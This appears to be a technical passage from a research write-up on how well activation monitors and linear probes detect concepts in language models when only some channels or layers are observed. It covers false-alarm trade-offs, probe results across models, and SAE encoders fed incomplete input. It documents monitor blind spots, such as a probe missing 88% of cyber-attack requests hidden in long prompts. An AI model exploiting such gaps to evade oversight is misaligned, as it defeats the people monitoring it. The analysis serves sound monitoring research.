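A monitor can detect a concept without recovering its feature if it finds some function of the observed channels that tracks the concept. How much missing channels impair detection depends on which channels carry the signal, how the noise in different channels is related, and how many false alarms the monitor's users will accept.

### Signal, noise and false alarms

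Suppose a concept shifts each of m channels by the same amount a, and each channel has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The best linear probe simply adds up the channels. Its quality is measured by d′, the difference between the average scores with and without the concept, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Adding up m channels multiplies the signal by m and the noise by √m, so

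d′ = √m · a/σ.

An observer with a quarter of the channels therefore has half the original d′. The AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of negatives, the probe detects a fraction Φ(d′ − 2.33) of positives.

| | All channels | A quarter of the channels |
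|---|---|---|
| d′ | 4 | 2 |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate | 95% | 37% |
| Detection at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 82% | 14% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor now misses nearly two cases in three instead of one in 20, even though its AUC is still a respectable 0.921. The lower rows matter more in practice, because harmful requests are rare and false alarms affect ordinary users. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set the thresholds for their probes.

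Noise in real activations is rarely independent, since much of it is the activity of other features, each of which affects many channels. For normally distributed noise, the best linear probe has

d′² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ,

where δ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes and Σ is the noise covariance. For a partial view, we delete the unobserved entries of δ and the matching rows and columns of Σ before inverting.

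Missing channels can have little effect on detection when noise is correlated across channels. Suppose one common fluctuation moves all the channels together, just as the concept does, and supplies 90% of the variance in the full-view score. Averaging over more channels does not reduce this fluctuation. If d′ is 4 in the full view, it is still 3.5 with a quarter of the channels, and detection at a 1% false-alarm rate falls only to 88%.

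When noise is correlated across channels, losing even one channel can also make a concept much harder to detect. Suppose the concept shifts channel 1 by two standard deviations and has no effect on channel 2, but the noise in the two channels has a correlation of 0.87. Subtracting 0.87 times channel 2 from channel 1 cancels most of the noise and gives a d′ of about 4. Without channel 2, d′ is 2. Losing channel 2 therefore reduces detection as much as losing three-quarters of the channels did in the first example, even though it doesn't shorten the concept's direction.

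### Probes on random subsets of neurons

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested how well linear probes work on random subsets of a layer's neurons in 30 image-recognition networks, mainly at the penultimate layer. For each subset size, they drew five random sets of neurons and trained a new probe on each. In one network, ResNet50, a probe on 20% of the 2,048 neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

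The table gives the share of neurons that they could discard while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

| Network | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Flowers (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| VGG16 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

This is a lenient standard. If the full layer gives 90% accuracy, a subset with 81% passes, although it makes nearly twice as many errors. The tasks with about 100 classes needed the most neurons. The lost accuracy came mostly from a few classes, so an average over many concepts could hide the loss of one that a monitor needs.

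Nanda and colleagues compared the random subsets with two other ways of reducing a layer to the same number of dimensions. Leading principal components did better than random subsets at small sizes, but the two were close above about 20% of the neurons. Random projections, in which every output mixes all the neurons, did clearly worse than random subsets. The simple model of independent noise does not predict this difference, because under that model a random projection to a quarter of the dimensions would roughly halve d′, just as a random subset would. Perhaps individual neurons in these layers have distinct roles that a random mixture blurs.

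The redundancy depended on the layer's width. In a version of ResNet50 whose penultimate layer had only eight neurons, probes needed more than 90% of the layer to come close to the full layer's accuracy. Dropout, which disables random neurons during training, made almost no difference to the redundancy, even though it would seem likely to spread information across neurons.

Two random subsets of ResNet50, each with 20% of the neurons, also had similar representations, scoring about 0.8 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. This score probably reflects a few high-variance directions and is weak evidence that both subsets retain every feature. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) derive the expected CKA when features have equal variance and two networks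 represent them along independent random directions. It is about m/(m + n) for m channels and n features. With 16,384 features and two separate sets of 1,024 channels, the expected CKA is about 0.06. Extending the calculation to ResNet50, and allowing for neurons that the two subsets share by chance, gives at most about 0.33, far below the measured 0.8.

Liu and colleagues show that sparse features can remain recoverable when CKA is near zero, so a low score would not prove that features were missing. In their simulations, two networks that shared only some features could even score higher than two with identical features, if the second pair compressed its features more heavily. Detection rates for particular concepts are therefore a better test of a partial view than its overall similarity to the full view.

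### Evidence from language models

Text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one vector, show similar redundancy. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a study by Takeshita and colleagues in which removing a random half of the dimensions only slightly harmed retrieval and classification. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports tests that kept only the first dimensions of each embedding. Classification was least affected, while retrieval and similarity judgments got steadily worse as more dimensions were removed. Even so, embeddings from one model, gte-Qwen2, lost only about 1.5 points on retrieval when cut to 512 dimensions, 14% of the original number.

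Some concepts are also easy to detect in a small projection of a model's hidden activations. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), for probes that used the difference between the class averages, the AUC on 64 principal components was always within one percentage point of the AUC on the full activations. However, one point can matter when AUC is close to 1. In the normal model above, a fall in AUC from 0.998 to 0.988 lowers detection at a 1% false-alarm rate from 95% to about 81%.

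Other signals seem to depend on very few channels. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) describes probes that distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. Adding noise to the channels with the largest probe weights sharply reduced accuracy, and in Mistral 7B, adding noise to a single channel was enough to do this. A random quarter of the channels would usually not include that channel. But the probe stayed fixed, so the test shows only which channels that probe relied on. A new probe might find the same signal in other channels.

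Deliberate deletions can do more damage than random ones. In *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024), researchers removed coordinates from BERT, an older language model, choosing the set whose removal made a detector of AI-written text more robust. Performance then fell dramatically on five of ten tests of linguistic properties, while removing layers had almost no effect on any of them.

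The word "neuron" can make such results look more comparable than they are. As *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) explains, probing researchers use it for any coordinate of a representation, while some interpretability researchers use it only for units inside an MLP, after the nonlinear function. A result about MLP units may not hold for the residual stream.

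### Where monitors read

A monitor that reads every channel of one layer can still fail if it reads the wrong layer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues on linear classifiers that separate true statements from false ones. The classifiers worked well on early to middle layers, but in later layers the information was either lost or no longer linearly separable.

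How much a monitor detects also depends on which part of the layer it reads. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for elements of behaviour such as "making a threat", which their system combines into logical rules. Detectors that read attention outputs found 95.5% of cases on average, compared with 82.3% for those that read MLP outputs. Both kinds of output have the same number of channels, so the difference comes from what the channels contain. The final system reads the attention outputs of several adjacent layers.

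A monitor can also fail by reading a suitable layer but combining its tokens badly. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who report that their findings informed the misuse probes deployed in Gemini, tested probes on cyber-attack requests placed in very long prompts. All the probes read the same middle layer. One that took a weighted average over all the tokens missed 88% of these requests, while a related probe that used its highest average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3%. The layer evidently contained the information, but averaging over a long prompt diluted it.

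In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) asked what a middle layer adds to the information available at a model's output. He trained linear probes to identify tokens that a model would predict worse than its confidence suggested. Each probe read every channel of one layer, so the restriction was on which layer it read and the linear form of its readout. He measured the rank correlation between the probe's score and the model's prediction error, controlling for the model's confidence and the length of the activation vector. A stricter version also controlled for the output of a small neural network that predicted the same error from every channel of the final layer.

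In the smallest GPT-2, the raw correlation was 0.514, but only 0.289 remained after the first controls. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60% of the correlation on average. A raw probe score can therefore greatly overstate what a monitor gains from internal access. The remaining correlations varied widely, even within a family:

| Model | Correlation beyond confidence | Also beyond the final-layer predictor |
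|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.296 | 0.084 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.144 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.300 | 0.144 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.216 | 0.161 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.191 | 0.059 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |

The values in the last column are small. A correlation of 0.144 accounts for about 2% of the variance in ranks. For the two larger Llama models, a linear probe on a middle layer added almost nothing to the final-layer predictor. Probing another layer did not help, and nonlinear probes on the 3B model did only slightly better.

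The Pythia models allow a more controlled comparison because they were trained on the same data with a similar procedure. The two sizes with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10 on the first measure, while the other six scored from 0.21 to 0.38. In one of the two low-scoring models, the correlation fell from 0.31 after about 2 billion training tokens to 0.11 by the end, even though the model's predictions kept improving.

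The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. No other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data cannot separate the effects of depth and head count. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, heads and channels but very different scores, so training must matter too. The study also covers only one target, prediction error, so other concepts may be readable in the larger Llama models.

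Carmichael also reports that the probe's direction lies among directions of low variance, which principal components and SAEs partly obscure. For rhetorical questions, by contrast, 64 principal components were nearly sufficient. A compressed log could therefore work well for one monitor and badly for another.

### Monitors without the original computations

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) restricted a different kind of access in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* Their monitors could use every layer, but in the control conditions the computations came from a different run of the model.

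The main task was to predict whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer to a moral question. Each monitor was a set of small trainable additions to the model. These were active only after the answer and could use the stored computations from the whole conversation. In the controls, the same model processed a transcript that the researchers had altered by paraphrasing the user's message, packing the original text into a single message, or adding a system prompt while keeping the original format. They trained a separate monitor for each condition, and every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run.

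| AUC | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer probabilities only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Access to the original run gave a consistent but small advantage, at most 0.014 over the best control. The last row uses no trained monitor, only the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers in the original run. That score did well overall but much worse on examples where paraphrasing changed whether the hint had an effect. Access to the original run's computations often helped more on those examples.

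An observer who has the model and the exact text may be able to fill some gaps in the recorded activations by running the model again. Oldfield and colleagues found that monitors trained on such a replay performed almost identically to monitors trained on the live computations. A developer short of storage could therefore regenerate activations for a monitor, as the Llama Scope team did for training, but an outside auditor without the model's weights could not. These experiments do not show how well a monitor works when channels are missing. The tasks were also simple, with one-token answers and no written reasoning, so the original run might matter more for longer behaviour.

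### Incomplete input to a full-view encoder

Some monitors will use an SAE that researchers trained and labelled on the full view. Its encoder first computes a pre-activation for each atom, which is a weighted sum of all the channels plus a bias. If the observer enters zero for a missing channel, that channel's term disappears from the sum. Losing a positive term lowers the pre-activation and can turn the atom off, while losing a negative term raises it and can turn the atom on when its feature is absent. Under TopK, an atom can also turn on or off because other atoms' pre-activations have changed.

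Channels with large averages cause the most trouble, because they shift the pre-activation on almost every input. Suppose the fourth of four channels is missing and normally has a value of 4, while the others are normally zero. Atom A has encoder weights of 0.5 on every channel and a bias of −3, and its feature adds 1.5 to each channel. Atom B has weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.5. With a ReLU, the codes are as follows:

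| Value used for the fourth channel | Code of A when its feature is present | Code of B on an ordinary input |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0 |
| Prediction from the other channels | 2 | 0 |

Zero-filling makes A miss its feature and B activate on every ordinary input. Filling in the average corrects the constant shift but doesn't restore the part of the missing channel that varies with the feature, so A's code is still too low. If an atom's encoder and decoder directions are the same, filling in the average keeps a fraction r² of the feature's contribution to the pre-activation, where r is the retained norm. In this example, r² is 0.75.

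Conditional imputation predicts the missing channels from the observed ones. With means μ and covariances Σ from a sample of complete activations, the linear prediction for the missing channels M is

x̂_M = μ_M + Σ_MO Σ_OO⁻¹ (x_O − μ_O).

This restores A's code exactly, because the feature always moves the four channels together. But the prediction depends only on the observed channels, so it cannot add information about the input.

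Filling in a missing channel with its average can make an encoder mistake a rare feature for a common one. In the first three-channel example, d₂ = (0, 0.8, 0.6) and d₃ = (0, 0.8, −0.6) both appear as (0, 0.8) without the third channel. If d₂ is nine times as common as d₃, the average third coordinate for this observation is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.48. The input completed with this value has an inner product of 0.93 with d₂ and 0.35 with d₃. An encoder that picks the best match will always choose d₂, even when d₃ is the true cause. Zero-filling instead produces a tie, which reveals the ambiguity.

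A single imputed value also leaves out the uncertainty in the prediction. If the predicted pre-activation is −0.5 and the prediction error has a standard deviation of 1, the true value is positive about 31% of the time, but the encoder outputs zero. That probability may be more useful than the best single guess when monitoring for rare, serious events.

When the same channels are always missing, retraining is a better option. The observer could train a new SAE, but its atoms would need new labels. If the observer has a sample of complete activations, it can instead keep the old dictionary and its labels, and train only a new encoder to predict the full-view codes from the observed channels. Testing this encoder on held-out complete activations shows which atoms' codes it can still predict. Rare features would need a large sample, since the encoder cannot learn to predict a code that is almost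 never active in training.

If the gaps vary, training with random masks can prepare one encoder for many of them. However, a standard SAE encoder uses the same weights for every mask. Giving it the mask as an extra input lets it add a different constant for each missing channel, which is enough to reproduce average-filling. It still cannot give more weight to a channel when a related one is missing, as conditional imputation does, though a deeper encoder could. Masked training may also worsen performance on complete input, as it did for the crosscoders trained with missing layers.

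### When a feature is inactive

When a monitor sees only some channels, an inactive atom may mean that the concept is absent or that the missing channels have hidden it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare interpretation to examining two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so an observer needs a magnet to tell them apart. Missing channels similarly limit which differences a monitor can find.

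The detection rates calculated earlier determine how much users can learn when a monitor raises no alarm. Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of inputs and the false-alarm rate is 1%. With all channels observed, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability that the concept is present from 1% to 0.05%. With a quarter of the channels observed, the probability falls only to 0.64%. If the concept has no effect on the observed channels, the probability stays at 1%, however many inputs the monitor checks.

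Inputs known to contain the concept help show whether an inactive atom means that the concept is absent or that the monitor can't detect it. If the atom stays inactive on those inputs too, its inactivity elsewhere is weak evidence that the concept is absent. The monitor may also have been trained on too little data. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Carmichael's probes detected almost no signal with fewer than about 400,000 training tokens but a clear signal with more than about 540,000. Probes with different starting weights gave very similar results even when the sample was too small, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that a signal is absent.

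Researchers commonly label an atom by looking at inputs that activate it, then test whether the label predicts activation on new text. Joshi and colleagues point out that this test establishes an association but doesn't show what role the feature plays in the model. In a partial view, even the association may describe only part of what the atom detects. If d₂ stands for French and d₃ for Latin, and French is nine times as common, most examples of the merged atom will be French. Researchers will probably label it "French", and the monitor will then report French whenever it encounters Latin. Labels from the full view also need new tests, because an atom that has lost part of its input may respond only to strong examples.

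Steering a model with a partial-view atom is riskier than using the atom for detection. Researchers steer by adding a feature's direction to the activation, but a partial-view atom has no coordinates in the missing channels. If the retained norm is 0.5, a push of length 1 along the rescaled atom moves the activation by 0.5 along the full feature and by 0.87 at right angles to it. The perpendicular movement may affect other features. A probe that detects a concept well can be an equally poor direction for steering. In the earlier two-channel example, the best probe has a large negative weight on channel 2 to cancel noise, so steering along it would change channel 2 even though the concept does not affect that channel.

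Claims about circuits, the groups of components that together produce a behaviour, are also harder to support. Two observed atoms may be active together because one influences the other or because an unobserved feature drives both. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues note that activations that predict refusal may not cause it, since an earlier layer could influence both. Deleting a component and measuring the change in behaviour provides stronger evidence, but only for that deletion and the prompts tested.

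When a monitor observes only some channels, deleting a feature without changing a behaviour is weaker evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on that feature. Suppose a researcher removes a feature with a retained norm of 0.5 from the observed channels. The part in the missing channels still has 87% of the feature's original length, and later layers can still use it. The behaviour might therefore stay the same even if it depends entirely on that feature.
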